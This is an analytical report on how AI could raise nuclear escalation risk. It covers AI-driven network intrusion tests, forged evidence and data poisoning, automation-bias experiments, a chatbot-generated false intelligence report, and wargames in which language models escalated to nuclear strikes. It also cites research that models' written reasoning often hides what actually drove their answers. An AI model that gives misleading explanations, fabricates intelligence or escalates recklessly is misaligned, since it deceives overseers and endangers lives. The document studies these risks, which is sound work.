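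AI is making it much cheaper to break into computer networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute said that both succeeded in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network.

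The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. So the results don't show that AI could break into a nuclear command network, which should be much better protected. But if skilled attacks become this cheap outside the laboratory, many more states and groups could afford to attack the ordinary military and company networks around nuclear forces. A sophisticated break-in would then be weaker evidence of a major power's involvement.

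### Forged evidence and public anger

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. Johnson tells the story in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point. The false story required no AI, and it fooled a senior minister. It did no lasting harm because Israel's defence ministry denied it and the two countries weren't already close to war.

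In 2019, an attack by militants led to a military crisis between India and Pakistan. Johnson points to the countries' territorial dispute, growing arsenals and implicit nuclear threats on social media, and argues that an outsider could easily have made such a crisis worse. He doesn't show that forged material changed either government's decisions that year.

A forgery can influence a government that doesn't believe it. Suppose a fake video shows Pakistani soldiers killing Indian villagers. India's leaders may suspect the video is fake but still order a limited air strike because the public demands revenge. Pakistan's leaders know the killings never happened, so they see the strike as unprovoked and look for another motive. A correction may come too late or fail to persuade. Johnson cites research suggesting that people accept fakes, even easily disproved ones, mainly because the fakes fit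 their existing beliefs.

Forgeries can also enter intelligence reports directly. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, interviewed 32 experts because it was concerned that human control of nuclear decisions may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology corrupts the information people rely on. The Arms Control Association describes a slower version, data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the examples used to train a warning or analysis system. The tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

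Governments also spread nuclear falsehoods openly. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, recalls Russia's false claim that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The evidence so far supports the claim that false nuclear stories spread and provoke threats, but there is much less evidence that they cause military escalation.

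### A war started by someone else

During the Cold War, people worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a war with each other, known as a catalytic war. This never happened, but Johnson argues that the danger deserves another look because the third party no longer needs to have nuclear weapons or even be a state.

In his most distinctive scenario, a group hacks two rival nuclear powers and makes each hack look like the other country's work. One country becomes convinced that a strike is coming and attacks first. The other, knowing it did nothing to provoke the attack, retaliates. Neither government believes the other's truthful denials, and each sees the other's retaliation as confirmation that it was hostile all along.

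Two other scenarios rely on forged evidence. In one, false satellite images and location data suggest that a state is moving its nuclear launchers, and its rival attacks before it can verify the data. In the other, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake of a rival's commanders planning a surprise attack, then leaks it into a third country's AI-assisted intelligence system.

Johnson acknowledges that these plots could fail. Software might detect the forgery, or the accused government might explain through private channels that its launchers hadn't moved. The double hack could also fail if the two governments shared information and discovered that both had suffered similar attacks at about the same time, which would suggest that an outsider was responsible. But each would have to tell an enemy which of its networks had failed, and believe what the enemy said in return.

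The plots also require two governments that are already prepared to believe the worst of each other. A hacker who attacked American and French networks would be unlikely to start a war between the two countries. Cheaper hacking and better forgeries therefore matter most between rivals such as India and Pakistan, where a third party would need to do less to provoke a war.

### Several ambiguous signals at once

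Officials could probably find an ordinary explanation for any one of these events, but they would have more trouble if several happened on the same day.

| What officials notice | An ordinary explanation | How it fits a plan for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| A warning satellite stops responding | A fault, or an attack meant to help conventional missiles get through | The enemy wants to hide its launch |
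| Foreign software appears in a command network | Espionage | The enemy wants to block orders to retaliate |
| Drones fly near missile bases | A search for conventional targets | The enemy wants to destroy the launchers |
| A video shows enemy generals discussing an attack | A forgery | Someone has leaked the plan |

A planned nuclear strike explains all four events, while the innocent account needs a separate cause for each. People usually prefer a single explanation to a string of coincidences. Checking the innocent causes also takes time, because satellite engineers, network specialists, air-defence officers and intelligence analysts would each have to investigate a different event. Even if the engineers traced the loss of contact with the satellite to a fault, the other three events would still fit a planned strike.

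Coincidences are more common than they seem, however. Suppose a government depends on 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing on any given day. Three or more will fail on the same day about 29 times a year. In a crisis, the events may also have a common cause other than an attack plan, since fear leads both sides to spy harder, fly more drones and spread more propaganda.

In November 2026, real organisations had to work out what was behind such a cluster, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they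 had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had occurred. They could investigate without having to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

According to the same report, the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to work to fix software flaws. Organisations are hurrying to repair weaknesses that AI has found, and hasty repairs can cause failures. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, fear of a cyberattack would give technicians more reason to hurry, and the resulting failures could look like the attack they were trying to prevent.

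## Why a human in the loop may not understand the crisis

A government facing several ambiguous signals at once can let software sort them and still require a person to approve every response. Governments that pledge human control promise this approval without specifying how much the person must understand. Depp and Scharre asked whether American policy would let an official bring the president an algorithm's recommendation for a nuclear attack, or whether someone would first have to study the data and form an independent judgment.

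No leader can understand everything about a crisis, and much of it doesn't matter to the decision. A crisis becomes dangerously incomprehensible when leaders must decide before they know something that would change their minds, such as whether the enemy has really launched a missile. This can happen in four ways, and better software would prevent only some of them.

### Four ways to lose track of a crisis

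Leaders may not have time to read the evidence. In Blair's timetable, a president has seven minutes to deliberate. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read 1,750 words in that time, or about four pages, without interruption.

Even with more time, there may be too much evidence to weigh. An official could read forty one-page reports in an hour, but those reports make 780 pairs, and the two reports in any pair might contradict each other or rely on the same source.

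Leaders may also receive advice whose reasons they can't inspect. The Arms Control Association warns that software trained on simulated attacks might misidentify a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one. If it did, its users would see only the conclusion.

Finally, the two sides may produce the crisis together without either being able to see all of it. In Johnson's Taiwan Strait scenario, neither government knows what the other's software has advised. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that people who intervene in such a process might even make the escalation worse.

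| What goes wrong | Could better software cure it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| No time to read the evidence | Partly: it can sort reports faster, but it can't move a deadline that the enemy sets | Forces that survive an attack, so leaders can wait |
| Too much evidence to weigh | Largely, if it removes duplicates and keeps reports that contradict its conclusion | More analysts, and time for them to work |
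| Advice whose reasons nobody can inspect | Only if people can check its reasons; greater accuracy isn't enough | Access to the original data |
| A joint process neither side sees whole | No, because half of the process is in the enemy's secret systems | Information from the enemy |

A short software-generated summary saves an official from reading forty reports, but the official then depends on the software to leave out only what is unimportant.

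Software also can't make up for a bad record that nobody checks. Military Times reported that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. The coordinates for the strike on the school in Minab reportedly came from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the error.

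### Understanding a crisis at the time and afterwards

Leaders can fail to understand a crisis while it is happening even if investigators can reconstruct it later. Few traders in May 2010 could have known why prices were collapsing, but regulators published the main sequence of events within five months. Johnson's scenario is more extreme, because it ends with two governments that can't work out what caused the war.

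In 1979, NORAD officers dismissed a false alarm within minutes. They didn't know its cause, but other sensors showed no missiles, which was enough for them to make the right decision. Nobody could ever reproduce the exact fault.

Detailed logs might help two governments agree on a ceasefire, but they would do little for a president who has only minutes to decide.

### Experiments on following machine advice

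Automation bias could make this worse, because people who trust a machine too much may not use the time and evidence they have. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how readily people accept a machine's advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

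Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about the technology had a 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% among people with some knowledge and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

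Switching can be reasonable, though. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many had good reason to accept help. Among those with little confidence in their own ability, correct use of the AI's advice rose with knowledge of AI, from about half the time to nearly 70%.

The closest evidence on military officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. It compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often. (The paper gives the rates as 6.5% and 11.6% in one place, and as 14% and 23% in another.) They were also less likely to think that AI is more accurate than people. More cadets disagreed than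 agreed, whereas more of the civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 percentage points.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education helps people trust AI to the right degree. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

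The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. In the experiment, the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, though it would ordinarily be sensible to trust a tested adviser more. Nuclear warning software could also be called extensively tested after years of simulations, without ever having been used during a real attack.

Greater accuracy can also make people check less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a system gives wrong advice once in 100 cases and its users catch 90% of the errors, one error gets through per 1,000 cases. If the system becomes ten times as accurate but its users stop checking, just as many errors get through.

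None of these participants faced a real enemy or had lives depending on their answers. Identifying an aircraft is also much closer to the work of an air-defence crew than to a president's decision about nuclear war.

### Patriot, the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

Air-defence crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting their machines and by misreading them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American systems with similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS.

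During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to respond. But in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Crews had learned from rote drills and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War to react quickly and trust the system.

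The Patriot case shows that requiring human approval can achieve very little if an organisation trains people to approve quickly. A Pentagon review also blamed the displays, software and procedures, so the case doesn't show that automation bias alone caused the deaths. The crews were judging single aircraft, and no enemy software was reacting to their decisions.

The Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgment, but in 1988 the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*,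 the year before.

This was close to the reverse of automation bias. The crew had better information than they acted on, so a more accurate machine might not have saved the airliner. The case provides little evidence about machines that produce advice faster than people can read it. But it shows how expecting an attack can affect what people see, and leaders in a nuclear crisis would have similar expectations.

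In December 2024 another AEGIS ship, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two American jets returning to their aircraft carrier. It hit the first and missed the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The crew had mistaken a jet for an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us", and word of a possible mistake spread through the strike group. Yet the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. In a nuclear crisis, a delay that long would use up most of the time a president has to deliberate.

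### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error came much closer to causing a confrontation between nuclear powers. A report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

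According to sources summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

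One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That may be an overstatement, since nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. The human check also worked, partly because ships move slowly. A false report about a missile launch would have left far less time to examine the original intelligence.

An officer who receives a chatbot's answer at least knows to question it, but this report's familiar format made the mistake harder to spot. The example also weakens Singer's argument that politicians are too sure of their own judgment to ask a machine about a nuclear strike, because a leader who would never consult a chatbot could still rely on a report that one had helped to write.

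### When accurate facts aren't enough

Leaders might receive accurate, readable information and still fail to grasp what a nuclear strike would do. Slovic and Lin attribute this partly to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. People's attention is also narrow, so leaders focused on saving troops or stopping an attack can overlook slower consequences such as famine.

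A survey asked nearly 3,000 Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Participants could support continuing a winnable ground war, or ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city and losing no more American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6% of the group told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and by 27.6% of another group told it would kill 2 million.

Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but 40% chose one of the two, mostly the smaller, which would kill 100,000 people. Comparing the strikes made people notice the difference in deaths, but it also made the smaller strike look moderate.

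The survey respondents were ordinary adults. The experiment didn't involve AI, so it doesn't test Slovic and Lin's argument that AI would add to these weaknesses by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. It does show that a person's choice can depend on which options appear together, and decision-support software would help determine which ones do.

### Would explanations help?

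Current AI models can explain their recommendations in fluent prose within seconds, but the explanations may not give the real reasons, so they may not make opaque advice easier to understand.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Today's models are far more capable, so these percentages may no longer hold. But the experiment shows that a convincing explanation can leave out what determined the answer.

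Suppose a commander asks an AI model whether the enemy's launcher movements justify a higher alert. The wording of the question might push the model towards saying yes, while its explanation mentions only the launchers. A president reading that explanation could not tell that a neutral question would have produced different advice.

Explanations of an AI system's output take time to read and can increase trust without improving judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage people to check the output for themselves.

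One way to check the system's explanation is to change the evidence and run the system again. If the recommendation stays the same after analysts remove the launcher movements, those movements probably weren't decisive, even if the explanation cites them. Staff could run many of these tests before a crisis and a few during one.

### What machine advice can correct

Leaders without AI also misread crises, and the *Vincennes* crew might have avoided disaster if they had believed their machine. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which would give officers another reason to doubt a false alarm. Petrov had to rely largely on his own knowledge of the system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that leaving technical details to software could ideally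 free people to think about strategic choices.

Suppose an officer correctly judges whether an alarm is real 80% of the time, software does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. An officer who always follows their own judgment will be right 80% of the time, and one who always defers to the software will be right 90% of the time. If the officer could tell which judgment was right whenever the two differed, the pair would be right 98% of the time, because both are wrong only 2% of the time.

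The best result therefore depends on the officer understanding why their judgment differs from the software's. An officer who has no time, or can't see the software's evidence, can do little better than defer to the software, which adds nothing to its accuracy. If the officer and the software rely on the same faulty sensor, even a careful comparison may not help.

Software could also suggest options that a frightened leader has overlooked. The Arms Control Association is critical of AI in nuclear operations but accepts that it might assess military options faster and more thoroughly than planners do. In Johnson's scenario, a useful system would have suggested asking Beijing about the launchers before sending a bomber. But the survey that Slovic and Lin describe is a reason to be cautious about adding options, because a smaller nuclear strike may start to look like restraint if the added options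 are larger ones.

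## Wargames with human players

Wargames put groups of people through a whole crisis, whereas each participant in the aircraft-identification experiments judged one object within seconds. Players take the roles of leaders or their advisers, make decisions in turns and see how the other side responds. Researchers have used these games to study what experienced people do when one or both sides have autonomous weapons or military AI.

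### RAND's game of thinking machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made some of the decisions. Their wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), was set in a future where China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but sent crewed vessels to fight. The United States and Japan kept most decisions with people and relied more on uncrewed vehicles.

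An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan gives the sequence of moves.

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system | Little changes, because the carrier isn't very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy | China watches |
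| On its AI's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port | The Americans can't see the point, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sinks | The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines |
| China shoots down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft | The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
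| China fires missiles at the fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties | The fleets withdraw out of range, and China declares victory |

The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

This was inadvertent escalation. China's attacks on the cargo ship and the aircraft killed nobody, so they may have seemed low-risk, but they led to the sinking of the submarine. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. She said that after the first people died, "It was a different game".

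Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves points more clearly to other causes. The Americans didn't understand the blockade, and both sides found it easy to attack uncrewed systems. Japan and the United States sank the submarine only after several provocations, and nothing in the account suggests they had only seconds to decide. The game is therefore better evidence that machines can cause misunderstandings than that they can act too fast for people to keep up.

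The RAND team also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attacker who kills a crew can expect retaliation, but might hope to get away with destroying a drone. People also take more risks with their own uncrewed machines. In a separate game about ground combat between American and Russian forces, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players often used robotic vehicles explicitly as bait.

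Yet losing a drone also gives the victim less reason to retaliate. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. The United States and Japan had the safer arrangement in the game, but it left them reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated.

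Players used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Setting missile defences to full autonomy warns an enemy that no hesitant officer will delay the response. The exercises near the Senkakus neither provoked China nor stopped the later blockade. Such a signal is also hard to send, because an enemy can see a warship but not its software settings.

Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If a government withdrew its ships to calm a crisis, a diplomat might connect the withdrawal with a conciliatory speech the day before, while software that tracks only ships might classify it as regrouping for an attack. RAND lists this expectation as an implication for deterrence, separately from what happened in the game. The report was exploratory and drew on a single game about a conventional conflict, so it can't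 show how often such a crisis would escalate or whether it would turn nuclear.

### When players know about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test, run in early 2023, of whether people handle a crisis differently when they know how far a nuclear-armed rival has adopted AI. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years of national security experience, led the fictional Green State, a nuclear power. Green's ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, which also had nuclear weapons.

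The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group learned how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's, while the other learned only that Purple had some.

Purple followed a script that the players didn't know about. In the second of three rounds, Purple fired missiles at Orange, killing four Green military advisers and as many as 20 Orange personnel. In the third, it attacked bases across the region, along with Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

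The two groups didn't differ significantly in their strategy, the force of their first response, the parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack, or their estimates of nuclear risk. But in the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left a way out, while the others hit harder with conventional weapons, arguing that they could "escalate to de-escalate".

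With so few players, the study could have missed important differences. Suppose 13 of 15 players in one group chose a forceful response and only 7 of 15 in the other did. That gap would fall just short of significance on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The one significant difference could be due to chance, because the researchers made at least six comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

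The results weaken the claim that leaders become reckless merely because their rival has AI. The study didn't test whether machines could escalate a crisis too fast for people to control, because Purple's moves were fixed and no software responded to Green's. If the difference in the last round is real, it points to a slower danger, in which leaders who don't understand an enemy's systems attack harder to compensate. Some players also noticed a risk that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice worse.

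### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. They then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams facing the same crisis, but the experts and the models never played against each other.

Each team advised the American president on an imagined confrontation in 2026 between an aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon, whatever they had advised, and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. They then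 had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

China's attitude affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. This is troubling because a decision to trust a weapon should depend on how often it makes mistakes. However, 48 teams may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates statistically indistinguishable from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But this count weights all actions equally, including opening fire, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically.

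In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more than the experts did, though only for automated targeting. After the misfire, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase defence production.

The experts may also have been better at sticking with de-escalation. Of the human teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 65% turned to aggressive ones in the second move, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o, though the margins of error overlap.

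The clearest difference was in how the teams argued. The models wrote out discussions between six imaginary advisers, who made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Describing every adviser as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the decisions. A leader who used such a simulation to hear a range of opinions would in effect hear only one. These models are now several generations old, so the exact differences may not apply to current ones.

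### Who keeps control of the machine

Players have often been reluctant to let AI act without approval. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) describes taking part in a game run in the autumn of 2025 by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. His team played senior Chinese military leaders deciding whether to turn on an AI system that coordinated a whole fleet's defences. The system had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. All the groups required human approval before it fired, and they kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became.

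As scripted, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. The game therefore shows which setting players preferred, but not whether human approval would have prevented the shooting.

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues found similar distrust in a game about AI in nuclear command. The players advised a leader during a crisis involving four fictional countries, and trusted human sources more than AI decision-support systems. They had few objections to an imaginary algorithm for limiting casualties, but one that analysed the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Even so, they were willing to leave the systems running during the crisis to see how well they worked.

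This result is the opposite of automation bias, but the players weren't typical leaders. They included AI researchers, who asked about testing and corrupted data. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different if all the players had been decision-makers.

Fear of losing command can make automation more attractive. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They varied whether a team's nuclear command system could be hacked, and whether the team could hack its enemy's. Vulnerable teams had no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but they were more inclined to give launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automated systems. Schneider and colleagues saw a greater danger in teams that could hack the enemy, because overconfidence led them into more aggressive counterforce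 campaigns.

These teams had a reason to automate even if they didn't trust machines, since an automated system might still work after a cyberattack cut leaders off from their forces. A government could decide to automate at the start of a crisis, or years earlier, and have little chance to reconsider once events sped up.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which took the part of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and protested to the United Nations.

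The model kept the pressure below open conflict and never made a direct nuclear threat. But its instructions penalised escalation, which accounts for some of this restraint, and experts on Russia thought the real government would be more volatile. Some players said the speed of the model's responses kept them under constant pressure. They also had trouble working out its goals, partly because it didn't consistently explain its choices. The game had mild forms of both problems in Johnson's flash war, the speed of events and the difficulty of understanding them. It didn't include AI advisers, so it couldn't show whether the attachés would have accepted a machine's recommendation to attack.

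### What human wargames can measure

Wargames are good at revealing misunderstandings that their designers didn't expect, such as the Americans' confusion over a blockade by one destroyer. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that the reasons behind players' decisions matter as much as the decisions, which makes the discussion afterwards essential. Games can also change experts' minds about policy. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that after a game about uncrewed fleets in the South China Sea, participants concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its drones even if China refused to. That is an informed opinion, but the game didn't measure how many accidents such rules would prevent.

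Estimating how likely a crisis is to escalate would take many more games. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds and their state of mind on the day. Repeating a game with the same kinds of people would make the result more precise, but it wouldn't show how Chinese or Russian officials would behave.

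Players also know that nobody will die, which makes it easier to try a risky move. League and Dawson say games encourage players to act more than they would in reality. Players can still take a game seriously, even though they aren't responsible for a real war. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American game in 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

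Machine speed is the hardest part of a flash war to reproduce in a game. Wolfe's game had five turns, each representing almost five hours. If each reply were 20% stronger than the last, as in the simple model of escalation, five replies would raise the intensity to only about two and a half times its starting level. A runaway exchange would still look like ordinary firmness when the game ended.

Designers could simulate a flash war more closely by letting two programs exchange dozens of moves between the players' turns, then asking the players to deal with the result. This would test whether players recognise that their own side's software helped cause the crisis, and whether they can stop it in time. The pace of escalation would still depend on the programs the designers chose.

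## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

Language models can play both sides of a simulated crisis many times, which no group of senior officials has time to do. Since 2024, researchers have used such games to study how readily the models escalate and what pushes them towards nuclear weapons. Because no person checks the models' decisions in these games, the results are evidence about the advice a decision-support system might give, but not about what a government would do with that advice.

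The first widely cited test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days, with the same model running all eight. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and let each country choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden jumps, even when the simulation began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in up to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%, and its stated reason in one case was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept.

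### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate test in his February 2026 paper *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

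On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. They moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

The models picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number, but the models saw only the actions' descriptions. A full-scale conventional assault was 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, several such strikes were 725, a threat to destroy major cities was 850, and strategic nuclear war was 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

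When a model chose an action at level 125 (announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons) or above, there was a 5–15% chance that the software would simulate an accident by raising the action one to three steps. Only the side whose action was raised was told that it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
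| Reached threats against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war by choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic nuclear war by accident | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages count each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of its game against itself.

Deadlines made the most difference to GPT-5.2. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in games with only the general 40-turn limit, and in all eight where the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

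A safety test without deadlines would therefore have made GPT-5.2 look far more restrained than it was. Payne suspects that the model's training discourages escalation without ruling it out, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. He concedes that his design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines also told the models that their government or country might not survive.

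Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

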